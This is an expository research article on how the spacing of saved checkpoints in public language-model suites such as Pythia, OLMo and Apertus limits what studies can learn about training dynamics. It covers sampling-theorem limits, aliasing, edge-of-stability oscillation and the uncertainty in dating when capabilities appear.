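# How checkpoint spacing shapes conclusions about training dynamics

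## Checkpoints and the public suites that release them

Training dynamics is the study of how a neural network changes during training. For language models, most of the evidence comes from checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at intervals during the run. Each checkpoint records the network at only one moment, so the choice of when to save checkpoints and which ones to analyse limits what researchers can learn about the run.

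### Steps, batches and trajectories

A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Even a small model has tens of millions of weights, and they start out random. At each training step, the computer takes a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted its tokens (the loss), and shifts the weights slightly in a direction that should reduce the loss. The learning rate controls the size of the shift. It usually rises during the first part of a run, called the warmup, and then falls slowly.

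A training run of T steps produces a sequence w(0), w(1), …, w(T), where w(t) is the full list of weights after step t. Researchers call this sequence the training trajectory because one can picture it as a path through a space with one dimension for every weight. A checkpoint is a saved point on that path, and a run's schedule is the list of steps at which its developers saved one.

Saving a checkpoint at every training step would take a lot of disk space. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) reports that the public checkpoints of one 1.4-billion-parameter model take up 436 gigabytes. There are 154 of them, so each takes about 2.8 gigabytes. The run lasted 143,000 steps, and saving every one would take about 400 terabytes, even for a model of this modest size.

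Researchers accept the gaps because a finished model shows little of the order in which it learned things. To recover that order, they run the same test on each checkpoint and plot the results against the training step. The test may measure behaviour. In *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*, Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak (2024) gave models a short story that contains the same list of three nouns twice, and measured how much better each checkpoint predicted the nouns the second time.

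Other tests examine a model's internal activity. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on this activity to see whether it could tell singular subjects from plural ones. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the classifier was almost perfect by step 512, while the model still chose between "is" and "are" at chance. The information was present before the model could use it in its output, which the final checkpoint alone could not have shown.

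### Linear and logarithmic spacing

The spacing, or gap, between two checkpoints is the number of steps or tokens separating them. Linear spacing keeps the gap constant, so a gap of d puts checkpoints at steps d, 2d, 3d and so on. Logarithmic spacing multiplies the step by a constant ratio r each time, so r = 2 gives checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on.

Whether a linear or a logarithmic schedule is finer depends on the stage of training. The relative gap is the number of steps between two checkpoints divided by the step t of the first. On a logarithmic schedule, where each checkpoint's step is r times the previous one, the relative gap is always r − 1. On a linear schedule with a fixed spacing of d steps, it is d/t, which shrinks as training continues. A gap of 1,000 steps doubles the model's total training if it begins at step 1,000 but adds less than 1% if it begins at step 142,000.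 Networks tend to change fastest early in training, so a purely linear schedule puts most of its checkpoints where the network is changing slowly.

Thinning means repeating an analysis on a subset of the checkpoints, such as every fifth one. Keeping every m-th checkpoint multiplies each gap by m on a linear schedule. On a logarithmic schedule, it raises the ratio between consecutive step counts to the power m, so keeping every third checkpoint of a doubling schedule leaves them a factor of eight apart.

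### What Pythia's schedule resolves

Most of this research relies on Pythia, a suite of models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built for such research at EleutherAI, a group that develops open language models. The suite originally had 16 models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. The group trained eight sizes on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and the same eight again on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. Every model received its data in the same order.

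All of them have checkpoints at the same 154 steps: step 0, before any training; the powers of two from 1 to 512; and every 1,000th step from 1,000 to 143,000. Each step processes a batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, so 1,000 steps cover about 2.1 billion tokens and the full run about 300 billion.

The schedule is thus logarithmic at the start and linear afterwards. Some of its gaps, worked out from the list of steps, are these:

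| From step | To step | Growth in step count | Tokens in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 512 | 2.00 times | 0.54 billion |
| 512 | 1,000 | 1.95 times | 1.02 billion |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2.00 times | 2.10 billion |
| 2,000 | 3,000 | 1.50 times | 2.10 billion |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 1.10 times | 2.10 billion |
| 142,000 | 143,000 | 1.01 times | 2.10 billion |

Between step 1 and step 2,000, the step count roughly doubles from one checkpoint to the next. This does little harm during the first few hundred steps, because a doubling there is only a handful of steps. The schedule is weak between steps 512 and 3,000, where the gaps between checkpoints are still large relative to the step count and have also reached their full absolute width.

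A good deal of learning happens in that stretch. In the noun-list test, Armeni and colleagues found that retrieval started to improve after about 1 billion tokens and levelled off at about 4 billion in all but the two smallest models. In Pythia's training, those token counts correspond to roughly steps 480 and 1,900, and only two released checkpoints (512 and 1,000) lie between them. In a study of the readout, the matrix that turns a model's last internal state into a score for each word in its vocabulary, He and colleagues found that it reorganises most between steps 512 and 1,600. The end of that window falls in the gap between the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000, as does the end of the learning-rate warmup, at step 1,430.

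Several circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that carry out a given task, also form around this time. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) review earlier work and report that a variety of circuits appear between 2 and 10 billion tokens, or steps 1,000 to 5,000. Five of the 154 released checkpoints fall in that range.

### Other public suites

Biderman and colleagues described their 154 checkpoints per model as far more than any other public suite offered. Among the suites they compared, GPT-Neo had the next most with 30, followed by BLOOM with 8 and OPT with 2. They left out a 2021 Stanford set of ten GPT-2 models, which had 600 intermediate checkpoints each but covered only two model sizes.

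Pythia had only one run per size and dataset, so researchers could not tell a regular feature of training from an accident of that run. Van der Wal and colleagues then trained nine more runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the initial weights and the make-up of the batches). With the originals, this gives 50 runs on the same schedule. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but two of the 410-million-parameter runs were outliers, and only those two showed sudden jumps in the loss.

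Newer suites follow much longer runs. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, releases checkpoints of its OLMo 2 models at least every 1,000 steps. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists OLMo 3 checkpoints from the first training stage that also fall on multiples of 1,000 steps. That stage covered about 5.9 trillion tokens in 1,413,814 steps, or about 4.2 million tokens per step and 4.2 billion between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart.

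*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earliest available checkpoint of Apertus, an open multilingual model, comes much later, 1.4% of the way through pretraining. The run covered about 15 trillion tokens, so that is roughly 210 billion tokens in, or two thirds of an entire Pythia run.

Two releases from 2026 instead provide closely spaced checkpoints from short runs. He et al. (2026) published checkpoints of 31-million-parameter models that differ only in learning rate or warmup length. For *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) retrained a Pythia model for 10,000 steps because the public checkpoints were too far apart to resolve a temporary dip below chance on one task.

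| Suite | First checkpoint after step 0 | Spacing | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | step 1 | doubling to step 512, then 1,000 steps (2.1 billion tokens) | one per size and dataset |
| PolyPythias | step 1 | as Pythia | ten at each of five sizes |
| OLMo 2 7B | step 1,000* | at most 1,000 steps (about 4 billion tokens) | one |
| OLMo 3 7B | step 1,000* | 1,000 steps (about 4 billion tokens) | one |
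| Apertus 8B | 1.4% of the run | about 210 billion tokens before the first checkpoint | one |
| 31M readout runs (2026) | step 1 | doubling to step 4,096, with two extra checkpoints | one per training recipe |
| pythia-160m-seed42-dense (2026) | step 10 | 10 steps to step 100, 50 to step 3,000, 200 to step 10,000 | one |

*Earliest trained checkpoint that Shirin Abkenar and colleagues used.

Because the newer suites start late, they can miss early learning. By step 1,000, OLMo 3 has trained on as many tokens as Pythia at step 2,000, when the larger Pythia models had already finished learning to retrieve nouns. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues tracked how models learn word endings and agreement. In Pythia they saw three phases: a flat start, a rapid rise and a plateau. For OLMo 2 they described only two, with the flat start merged into the rise. But Pythia's flat phase ended before 100 million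 tokens, which OLMo reaches at about step 24. A study whose first trained checkpoint is at step 1,000 would report two phases whether or not a third existed. Abkenar and colleagues make the same point about OLMo 3, regretting that its developers released no checkpoints near that first turning point.

Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B Early Training Checkpoints* describes a separate set of checkpoints that the institute generated after finishing the original 1B model. They cover the first 37,000 steps, again 1,000 steps apart, so they fill in the early part of the run without reducing the spacing between checkpoints.

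### How studies choose among the checkpoints

Few studies use everything a suite offers. *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2024) came close, analysing 143 checkpoints per model, but left out all models above 1 billion parameters to limit computation. Researchers usually use fewer checkpoints to save computing time. In Wang and colleagues' most detailed protocol, measuring one point in a 410-million-parameter model took about 25 minutes, or more than two days for the 123 points they examined.

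Armeni and colleagues ran their main experiment on 18 of Pythia's checkpoints. To compare the results with standard benchmarks, they switched to 27, because EleutherAI had published scores for those steps. The 27 are all the checkpoints up to step 1,000, then step 3,000, and every 10,000 steps from 13,000 to 143,000. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues used the same 27. Van der Wal and colleagues also used them for their accuracy tests, even though they had just released the full schedule for 45 new runs.

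Results on this grid can agree with one another and still miss the same changes, because the grid skips step 2,000 and includes no steps between 3,000 and 13,000, a gap of 21 billion tokens. Van der Wal and colleagues report that agreement between seeds settles at around step 10,000, but the nearest steps they evaluated on either side are 3,000 and 13,000.

The number of checkpoints in a study is a poor guide to how well they cover training. Two studies of Pythia's 1.4-billion-parameter model each used 19. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) placed 14 of them at step 1,000 or later, and its widest gap runs from step 96,000 to step 143,000. *The Ignition Index* (2026) kept every early checkpoint but only eight from step 1,000 on, and its last gap, from step 64,000 to step 143,000, spans 55% of the training run. Wang and colleagues used 123 checkpoints, spaced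 far more densely than in either study, but started at step 7,000 to keep warmup out of their measurements.

Comparisons across suites tend to be coarser still. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, examined nine models from Pythia, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and LLM360 (whose 7B models Amber and Crystal also come with intermediate checkpoints). They used about 20 checkpoints per model from at most the first trillion tokens and reported a spacing of roughly 20 billion tokens, though 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a full trillion would be 50 billion apart. Even 20 billion tokens is about 9,500 Pythia steps. They studied the order in which skills appear. A coarse grid can preserve that order for skills that appear far apart, but skills that appear between the same two checkpoints will look simultaneous.

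### Missing and faulty files

A published schedule also doesn't guarantee that every checkpoint file is present and correct. EleutherAI hosts the Pythia models on Hugging Face, where the user yumpus listed ten checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter model that had no weights, including steps 5,000 and 6,000 (*Step 51000 for pythia-12b missing*). Until EleutherAI supplied the weights, there were no usable checkpoints between steps 4,000 and 7,000.

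The same list included step 116,000 of Pythia-1B, but here the replacement was also wrong. Wang and colleagues compared its weights with those of its neighbours. The checkpoints at 115,000 and 117,000 are close to each other, as expected late in training, but the one between them appears to come from a different run. The file listing for that step of EleutherAI's *pythia-1b* shows an ordinary weights file of 2.09 gigabytes, with no sign of the error. In a plot of the whole trajectory, the model would appear to jump to a distant state and return within 2,000 steps. Wang and colleagues excluded every measurement that used the file, which meant six consecutive points for measures with a five-checkpoint history.

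### Missed, misdated, miscounted

A checkpoint study can miss events that fall between checkpoints or misdate the changes it detects. *Early Weight Averaging meets High Learning Rates for LLM Pre-training* (2023) sampled Pythia every 3,000 steps and acknowledges that it may have missed loss spikes, brief jumps in the loss, in all but one of its models. On the 27-step grid, a skill absent at step 1,000 and present at step 3,000 could have appeared at any point in the intervening 4 billion tokens of training.

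He and colleagues measured how far the readout's components rotated between consecutive checkpoints of their small models. In three of four runs, the largest rotation came late, between a checkpoint near step 2,479 and the one at step 4,096. That gap was about 1,600 steps, the longest in the schedule, while the gap before it was under 450. The spacing was uneven by accident, because the trainer had saved an extra checkpoint when an 11-hour computing slot ran out. He and colleagues attributed the late peak to the long interval and based their conclusions about timing on a different measure.

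## What sampling theory says about saved checkpoints

Checkpoints can mislead even when they are evenly spaced, if the quantity of interest changes too quickly between them. Communication engineers studied this problem first, and their main result, the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, gives conditions under which separate measurements determine the whole curve.

### The theorem

Almost any curve is a sum of regular waves. Each wave has a period, the time it takes to complete one cycle, and a frequency, the number of cycles per unit of time. A curve is band-limited if it contains no wave above some highest frequency B. According to the theorem, evenly spaced samples determine such a curve completely if the sampling rate f_s satisfies

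f_s > 2B.

Samples spaced d steps apart have a rate of 1/d per step, so every wave in the curve must have a period longer than 2d. The value at any step t then follows from the samples:

x(t) = Σ x(nd) · sin(π(t − nd)/d) / (π(t − nd)/d),

where n runs over all whole numbers. Each sample contributes a ripple that equals 1 at its own step and 0 at every other sampled step.

Claude Shannon included the sampling theorem in his 1948 and 1949 papers, which founded information theory. According to *The Origins of the Sampling Theorem* (1999), he said the theorem was common knowledge among communication engineers but did not seem to have appeared explicitly in their literature.

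From step 1,000 onwards, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so only oscillations with a period above 2,000 steps (about 4.2 billion tokens) can be reconstructed from them. A period of exactly 2,000 steps is not enough, because the wave crosses zero every 1,000 steps, and if the checkpoints fall on the crossings, every measurement is zero.

### How a fast cycle comes to look slow

Faster waves do not simply drop out of the record. They reappear as slower ones, an effect called aliasing. Take a wave of frequency f, measured at steps 0, d, 2d and so on. The n-th measurement is cos(2πf·nd). Adding or removing a whole number of cycles per gap changes nothing at the measured steps, so for any whole number k,

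cos(2πf·nd) = cos(2π(f − k/d)·nd).

If a metric oscillates at frequency f and checkpoints are saved every d steps, the samples fit the frequency f − k/d just as well as f, for any integer k. A reader who connects the plotted points will see the slowest wave that fits, whose frequency is the smallest value of |f − k/d|.

The extreme case is a quantity that flips sign at every step (+1, −1, +1, −1). At any even spacing, every measurement has the same sign and the quantity looks constant. At an odd spacing, it alternates between checkpoints, so a spacing of 999 steps would give an apparent period of 1,998 steps. Of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, only step 1 is odd, so the quantity would have the same sign at all the others. Dahiya and Blondin's rerun is dense, but all its gaps are even, and the quantity would still look constant.

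A cycle slightly longer than the gap between checkpoints is more misleading than one the checkpoints hide, because it produces a false pattern. Suppose a model's accuracy on some task rises and falls every 1,100 steps and a researcher measures it every 1,000. Each gap covers 10/11 of a cycle, so each measurement lands 1/11 of a cycle earlier in the cycle than the last. After 11 gaps, or 11,000 steps, the measurements return to their starting point in the cycle. Subtracting the frequencies gives the same period: 1/1,000 − 1/1,100 = 1/11,000. Between steps 1,000 and 143,000, the accuracy would go through about 129 cycles, but the plot would show about 13 slow, smooth ones.

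### Oscillation at the edge of stability

Neural networks produce a fast oscillation of this kind, at least under full-batch gradient descent, where every step uses all the training data. The loss along one direction in weight space can be modeled as a valley, ½Sx², where x is the distance from the bottom and S is the curvature. One step with learning rate η replaces x with (1 − ηS)x. If ηS is between 1 and 2, each step crosses the bottom and lands closer to it on the other side. If ηS is above 2, each step lands farther away. With a curvature of 20, a learning rate of 0.09 multiplies x by −0.8 at every step, so the swings die out, while a rate of 0.11 multiplies it by −1.2, so they grow.

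The curvature in the steepest direction is called the sharpness, and the swings start to grow once it passes 2/η. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that the sharpness tends to rise until it reaches 2/η and then hovers at or just above it. In one experiment they trained a small network on 5,000 images with a learning rate η of 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. Once the sharpness crossed 200, the weights began to swing along the steepest direction. The loss kept falling at first, spiked after about 215 steps, and then fell unevenly.

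*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian et al., 2024) explains why the swings don't make training diverge. The paper expands the gradient around the midpoint of the oscillation. One term pushes the weights back across the valley and changes sign with each swing, so it cancels over time. Another term, proportional to the squared distance from that midpoint, always pushes towards flatter regions. When the swings grow, this second term lowers the sharpness below the threshold, and the swings shrink again. The paper models the averaged path as a smooth curve, the central flow, which stayed close to the real trajectory in many of its experiments.

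Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, writes the weights at step t in a form that makes the effect of spacing easy to read off:

w(t) ≈ c(t) + (−1)^t · x(t) · u(t).

Here c is the centre of the oscillation, u its direction and x its half-width, all of which change slowly compared with the sign. If checkpoints are an even number of steps apart, the sign is the same at every checkpoint, so they don't show the oscillation. However, the saved weights are all on the same side of c, where the loss is higher than at c. When the sharpness S along u equals 2/η, where η is the learning rate, the excess loss ½Sx² equals x²/η. At a learning rate of 0.01, a half-width of 0.01 adds 0.01 to the loss.

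The half-width can change a lot within one Pythia gap. If the sharpness is 1% above the threshold, the swings grow by about 2% per step and become a hundred times larger in roughly 230 steps. A burst could begin, peak and fade between two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. In a sparse plot of the loss, a series of bursts would look like scatter, or like a false slow wave if they recurred regularly.

It is less clear how far this carries over to language models, which are trained on small random batches, usually with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes continuous-time theory for Adam in this regime as underdeveloped. The simplest smooth approximation allows no oscillation.

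Two experimental studies tested how close language-model training comes to instability. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, simulated training on a local approximation of the loss at various learning rates. In one run, the simulation stayed stable at the learning rate in use but diverged at 1.2 times that rate. Across models of up to 787 million parameters, training was usually at the edge of stability, but not when the learning rate or the batch was small enough. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, varied both batch size and learning rate for a 150-million-parameter model. They concluded that small-batch training is also at an edge of stability, where the instability comes from the randomness of the batches. They suggest that Cai and colleagues' simulations, at most 50 steps long,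 covered too few tokens to detect this instability.

Meterez and colleagues found the same kind of edge with batches of 1,024 sequences as in full-batch training. Pythia's batches also hold 1,024 sequences, each twice as long, so its weights plausibly have a flip-flop component. This is only an inference from a different and much smaller training run, and a run can be close to instability without alternating cleanly at every step. Both studies also found that runs leave the edge as the learning rate decays, so the effect should be weaker late in training.

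### Why the theorem rarely justifies a schedule

The sampling theorem can justify a checkpoint spacing only if the training curve is band-limited, its highest frequency is known and the checkpoints are evenly spaced. Usually, none of these conditions is met.

No curve that starts and stops is strictly band-limited, so no training curve is. Slepian pointed out in *On Bandwidth* that one can argue just as easily that real signals must be band-limited as that they cannot be. In practice, engineers can often ignore the waves above some frequency because they are too weak to matter. They can't assume this for a training curve with a sudden jump, because a perfectly abrupt jump contains waves of every frequency, and their strength falls only in proportion to 1/f. Spreading the jump over 200 steps weakens the fastest waves, but recovering its shape would still take checkpoints roughly 100 steps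 apart or closer.

Aliasing is a bigger problem for noise than for signals that weaken at high frequencies, because noise may not weaken there. If a metric has an independent random error at each step, measuring it every 1,000 steps doesn't change the size of the error. Aliasing makes all of that variation appear at periods of 2,000 steps or more, where a few high or low values in a row can look like a trend.

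The highest frequency is also unknown before the run. *Towards a Cost vs. Quality Sweet Spot for Monitoring Networks* (Yaseen, Arzani and colleagues, 2021) applied the sampling theorem to data-centre measurements, whose rate of change can be physically limited, as when a processor heats and cools. Even there, the sampling rate needed for temperature readings differed between devices by a factor of more than 3,000, and rates also changed over time on the same device.

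A single language model contains a similar spread. Everett and Paquette (2026) note in *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions* that the weights representing common tokens receive a gradient at every step, while those for rare tokens go long intervals without one. Weights change once per step, so nothing can oscillate faster than a flip at every step, and this is the only limit on frequency that is certain in advance. A schedule based on this limit would have to save every step, which takes too much storage even for a modest model.

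Logarithmic schedules violate the sampling theorem's requirement of even spacing. Mathematicians have extended the theorem to uneven samples, provided that the average rate is high enough, but on a logarithmic schedule the rate keeps falling during the run. Pythia's early checkpoints don't help resolve a cycle at step 50,000. Plotting the metric against the logarithm of the step makes the spacing even again. On a doubling schedule, the checkpoints can then resolve a wave only if each cycle takes more than two doublings, so a cycle that begins at step 100 must end after step 400. An oscillation with a fixed period in steps eventually becomes too fast for such a schedule.

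Developmental psychologists have faced the same difficulty in deciding how often to observe children. *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?* (Adolph, Robinson and colleagues, 2008), which tracked infants' motor skills day by day, argues that the sampling theorem applies only to wave-like data whose highest relevant frequency is known in advance. It also reports an objection from Collins and Graham (2002) that researchers need to know the shape of the curve to choose the spacing, but can't find the shape without first choosing a spacing.

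Collins and Graham thought researchers could still make a reasonable choice of spacing despite this circle. In a passage that Timmons and Preacher (2015) quote in *The Importance of Temporal Design*, they compare the choice to a power analysis, which calculates how many subjects an experiment needs. That calculation also depends on something unknown, the size of the effect, so researchers make an informed guess from theory, pilot studies and earlier work. The guess about spacing can change what a study finds. Collins and Graham found separate stages of trying alcohol, tobacco and marijuana in monthly surveys of adolescents, but the tobacco stage disappeared when the surveys were ten months apart.

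Researchers who train networks have an advantage over psychologists because they can repeat a run and save more checkpoints where the first pass looked interesting. But a coarse first pass may make the wrong part of training look interesting, so repeating the run only partly solves the problem of needing to know when changes happen before choosing when to save checkpoints.

### Averaging before sampling

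Engineers guard against aliasing by removing fast waves before they sample. The simplest filter for a training metric is an average over all the steps in each gap. For a wave of period P and a window of L steps, averaging multiplies the wave's height by about

|sin(πL/P) / (πL/P)|.

Averaging over a 1,000-step window exactly cancels the flip at every step. It reduces both the 1,100-step cycle and the false 11,000-step wave that cycle creates to 10% of their height. A real 3,000-step cycle keeps 83% of its height. Independent noise falls by a factor of about 32, the square root of 1,000.

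*Sampling Development* (Adolph and Robinson, 2011) recommends daily summaries of a child's behaviour over spot checks, because spot checks mix up development with the daily rhythm of activity. An observer who visits at the same hour every day sees only one phase of that rhythm, much as an even checkpoint spacing catches only one side of a flip.

The drawback is that developers have to compute the metric during the run, because the weights between checkpoints no longer exist afterwards. This takes little extra compute for the training loss, which they normally log anyway, but a lot for a long behavioural test.

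Saving averaged weights takes fewer resources, but a quantity measured at the averaged weights can differ from the average of that quantity over the raw weights. Cohen and colleagues (2024) show that the loss at the averaged weights is lower than the average of the losses, because the averaged weights are near the valley floor while the raw ones are on its walls. The squared size of the gradient is also much smaller at the averaged weights. For some quantities, including the network's outputs, they found hardly any difference. A study that uses averaged weights should therefore state which kind of average it reports, particularly when comparing its loss values with those from raw checkpoints.

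### Sampling at two rates

Aliasing depends on the spacing, so changing the spacing can expose it. Yaseen and colleagues describe a test from earlier work that samples the same signal at two rates whose ratio is not a whole number, then compares the frequencies that appear. A real slow wave has the same period in both records, while an alias usually does not. Noise can also make the records differ, so Yaseen and colleagues suggest filtering it out first.

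The cycles of 1,100 and 11,000 steps show what happens at different spacings:

| Spacing | Apparent period of a 1,100-step cycle | Apparent period of an 11,000-step cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 11,000 steps | 11,000 steps |
| 2,000 steps | 11,000 steps | 11,000 steps |
| 3,000 steps | 11,000 steps | 11,000 steps |
| 1,500 steps | 4,125 steps | 11,000 steps |

Keeping only every second or third Pythia checkpoint does not change the false wave. Both sets come from the same 1,000-step grid and inherit its aliases, even though the ratio of their spacings, 2,000 and 3,000 steps, is not a whole number. Thinning can reveal aliasing that it introduced, but not aliasing already present in the full schedule. To detect existing aliasing, a researcher needs checkpoints at steps that are not multiples of 1,000, and after step 1,000 those require a new training run.

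Saving checkpoints at two spacings, 1,000 and 1,500 steps, would still miss a flip at every step, because both numbers are even. More generally, any cycle that repeats a whole number of times in 500 steps looks constant at both spacings. Spacings with no common divisor greater than 1, such as 1,000 and 1,499, avoid this problem.

### Why interpolation cannot fill the gaps

A smooth curve through the checkpoints adds no information about what happened between them. If a curve fits measurements at steps 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and so on, then adding h(t)·sin(πt/1,000) to it, for any function h, produces another curve that fits equally well, because the sine is zero at each of those steps. Choosing the smoothest curve means assuming that training changed smoothly between checkpoints, and measuring the same checkpoints more precisely would not test that assumption.

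We also can't tell from a sparse record how much denser it should have been. Yaseen and colleagues estimate the required sampling rate from the frequencies that hold 99% of a signal's energy, but this works reliably only if the original sampling was fast enough. Otherwise, aliasing causes fast oscillations to be counted as slow ones.

A theory of the training dynamics can sometimes recover information that saved checkpoints miss. In the central-flow theory, when the weights oscillate along a single direction, the average squared half-width of the oscillation can be calculated from the gradients of the loss and of the sharpness at one point on the averaged path. A researcher with a single set of averaged weights could therefore estimate the size of an oscillation that no checkpoint captured. However, the theory covers only full-batch training, and its errors tend to be larger with cross-entropy,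 the loss that language models use.

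## Dating when something appears and judging whether it was sudden

Many checkpoint studies aim to identify the training step at which a model starts to do something, such as copy repeated text or match verbs with their subjects. Interpolation can't recover what happened between two saved checkpoints, so these studies can at best give an interval in which the change occurred. The width of that interval and whether the change looks sudden both depend on the checkpoint schedule.

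### What counts as an onset

The onset of a behaviour or internal structure is the training step at which it first meets a stated criterion. The criterion needs a threshold and often has a persistence rule, which sets how long the model must stay above the threshold. Different thresholds and persistence rules can give very different onsets for the same run.

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained small language models on eight tasks such as addition and sorting. The study dated each skill to the first step at which accuracy reached 50% and stayed there for three checkpoints in a row. Billa also tried dating each skill to when the log-probability of the correct answer reached the halfway point between its first and last values. By that criterion, the skills appeared 3 to 15 times earlier, when accuracy was typically between 0 and 15%. Billa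 kept the accuracy criterion because a model at that stage could not yet do the task.

A threshold defined relative to a run's own scores can shift for reasons unrelated to the onset. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, first dated copying to the point where a model reached half its best score. In one Pythia run, an outlier late in training raised the best score and made the date unreliable, so Howe switched to a fixed threshold.

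Persistence rules guard against false onsets, which become more likely as checkpoints get denser. If noise pushes a score over the threshold at 2% of the checkpoints before the true onset, the chance of at least one false crossing is about 10% with five such checkpoints and 64% with fifty. Requiring the score to exceed the threshold at three checkpoints in a row nearly removes the problem if the errors are independent.

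But a rule that counts checkpoints requires more training at some points in the run than at others. Billa saved a checkpoint every 100 steps at first, then every 500 and finally every 2,000, so "three in a row" spanned 200 steps early on and 4,000 near the end. On Pythia's schedule, the same rule spans 384 steps if it starts at step 128 and 2,000 steps if it starts at step 1,000.

Some researchers use a statistical method to date a change, but the date can depend on which method they choose. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a model on 100 million words and tested it on 67 classes of sentence pairs, with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence in each pair. To date when the model began to treat the two kinds of sentence differently, they used two change-point methods, which look for the place where a series of measurements shifts. For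 one class involving questions, the first method gave step 350 and the second gave step 9,750. For a class involving complex noun phrases, the first gave step 28,000 and the second gave step 9,750.

Their preferred method, CUSUM, compares the average over all checkpoints before a candidate date with the average over all checkpoints after it. Each checkpoint counts equally, no matter how much training it represents. Saving extra checkpoints in one part of the run could therefore change the estimated date even if the model trained identically.

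### The interval behind a date

Suppose a model fails a criterion at step a and meets it at the next checkpoint, step b. The onset is then interval-censored, which means we know only that it happened between two observations. Write d for the gap b − a. If every step in the gap is equally likely, the best single estimate is the midpoint, with a standard error of

d / √12.

For a gap of d = 1,000 steps, the typical error is about 289 steps. Reporting b, the first checkpoint that meets the criterion, makes the date late by d/2 on average and doubles the typical error to d/√3.

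| Gap | Width | Standard error of the midpoint | Average delay if b is reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, steps 512 to 1,000 | 488 steps | 141 steps | 244 steps |
| Pythia, after step 1,000 | 1,000 steps | 289 steps | 500 steps |
| 27-checkpoint grid, steps 3,000 to 13,000 | 10,000 steps | 2,887 steps | 5,000 steps |

Assuming that a change was equally likely to appear at any step between two checkpoints is reasonable for a 1,000-step gap late in a run. The assumption is more doubtful when the total number of training steps doubles across the gap, because networks tend to change faster early in training. Between steps 1,000 and 2,000, the midpoint is 1,500 on a linear scale and 1,414 on a logarithmic scale, and there is often little reason to prefer one over the other.

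Repeating the run does not always reduce the error. If ten runs all pass the threshold between checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the midpoint is used as the estimated onset, every estimate is 1,500. Their standard deviation is zero, although the true onsets could be almost 1,000 steps apart.

Ties like these are common when events lie close together. If two onsets are δ steps apart and δ is smaller than the spacing d, they fall in the same gap with probability 1 − δ/d, assuming that the grid's starting point is random. Two skills that appear 300 steps apart will tie 70% of the time at 1,000-step spacing. Timmons and Preacher describe surveys of adolescents in which such a tie hid the tobacco stage, because alcohol and tobacco use seemed to start together.

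Manna and colleagues list 23 classes in which their model ended up preferring the ungrammatical sentences. CUSUM dated 15 of them to two checkpoints: seven to step 350 and eight to step 1,250. We can't tell from those dates which of the seven came first.

The uncertainty is wider for a peak or a low point than for a threshold crossing. If a smooth curve with a single peak is highest at one checkpoint, the true peak can lie anywhere between the checkpoints on either side, a range of two gaps. He and colleagues measured when the components of their small models' readouts were strongest. Raising the readout's learning rate fourfold moved the median peak one checkpoint earlier, from step 128 to step 64, and another fourfold increase moved it to step 32. Halving the warmup left the peak at step 64. On a doubling schedule, a single component that is strongest at the step-64 checkpoint could peak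 anywhere from step 32 to step 128, so halving the warmup may have had an effect too small to detect with this checkpoint spacing.

### When the first checkpoint already meets the criterion

If a model already meets the criterion at the first available checkpoint, researchers know only that the onset came at or before that checkpoint. Work on persona vectors shows how much this limit matters when comparing suites.

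A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. To find the vector for "evil", Moskvoretskii and colleagues had each checkpoint continue descriptions of a malicious character and a kind one. They kept the continuations that a judge model rated as coherent and in character, then subtracted the average activity for the kind character from the average for the malicious one. If the vector captures the trait, adding it to the model's activity should make it write more malicious text. Adding random directions of the same size had almost no effect.

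The group studied 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3, the first three at 4.2, 8.4 and 13 billion tokens. The earliest checkpoints yielded no usable trait vectors, because their text was incoherent or did not express the trait. Vectors appeared at the 13-billion-token checkpoint, 0.22% of the way through pretraining, so the first of them became extractable between about 8.4 and 13 billion tokens. Vectors for different traits appeared at different points, and the one for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

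In Apertus, the method already worked at the first checkpoint, 210 billion tokens into the run. The paper treats this as a replication, and the result does show that the vectors exist early in a second model. But they could have appeared at 13 billion tokens, as in OLMo 3, or as late as 210 billion.

The emergence times reported by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who describe them as lower bounds, are upper bounds on when the vectors formed. The vectors may have formed before the first checkpoint where extraction worked, but not after it. The same is true of OLMo 3 if the question is when the model first represented a trait internally. The method needs fluent text, so it could have failed at 8.4 billion tokens even though the representation already existed.

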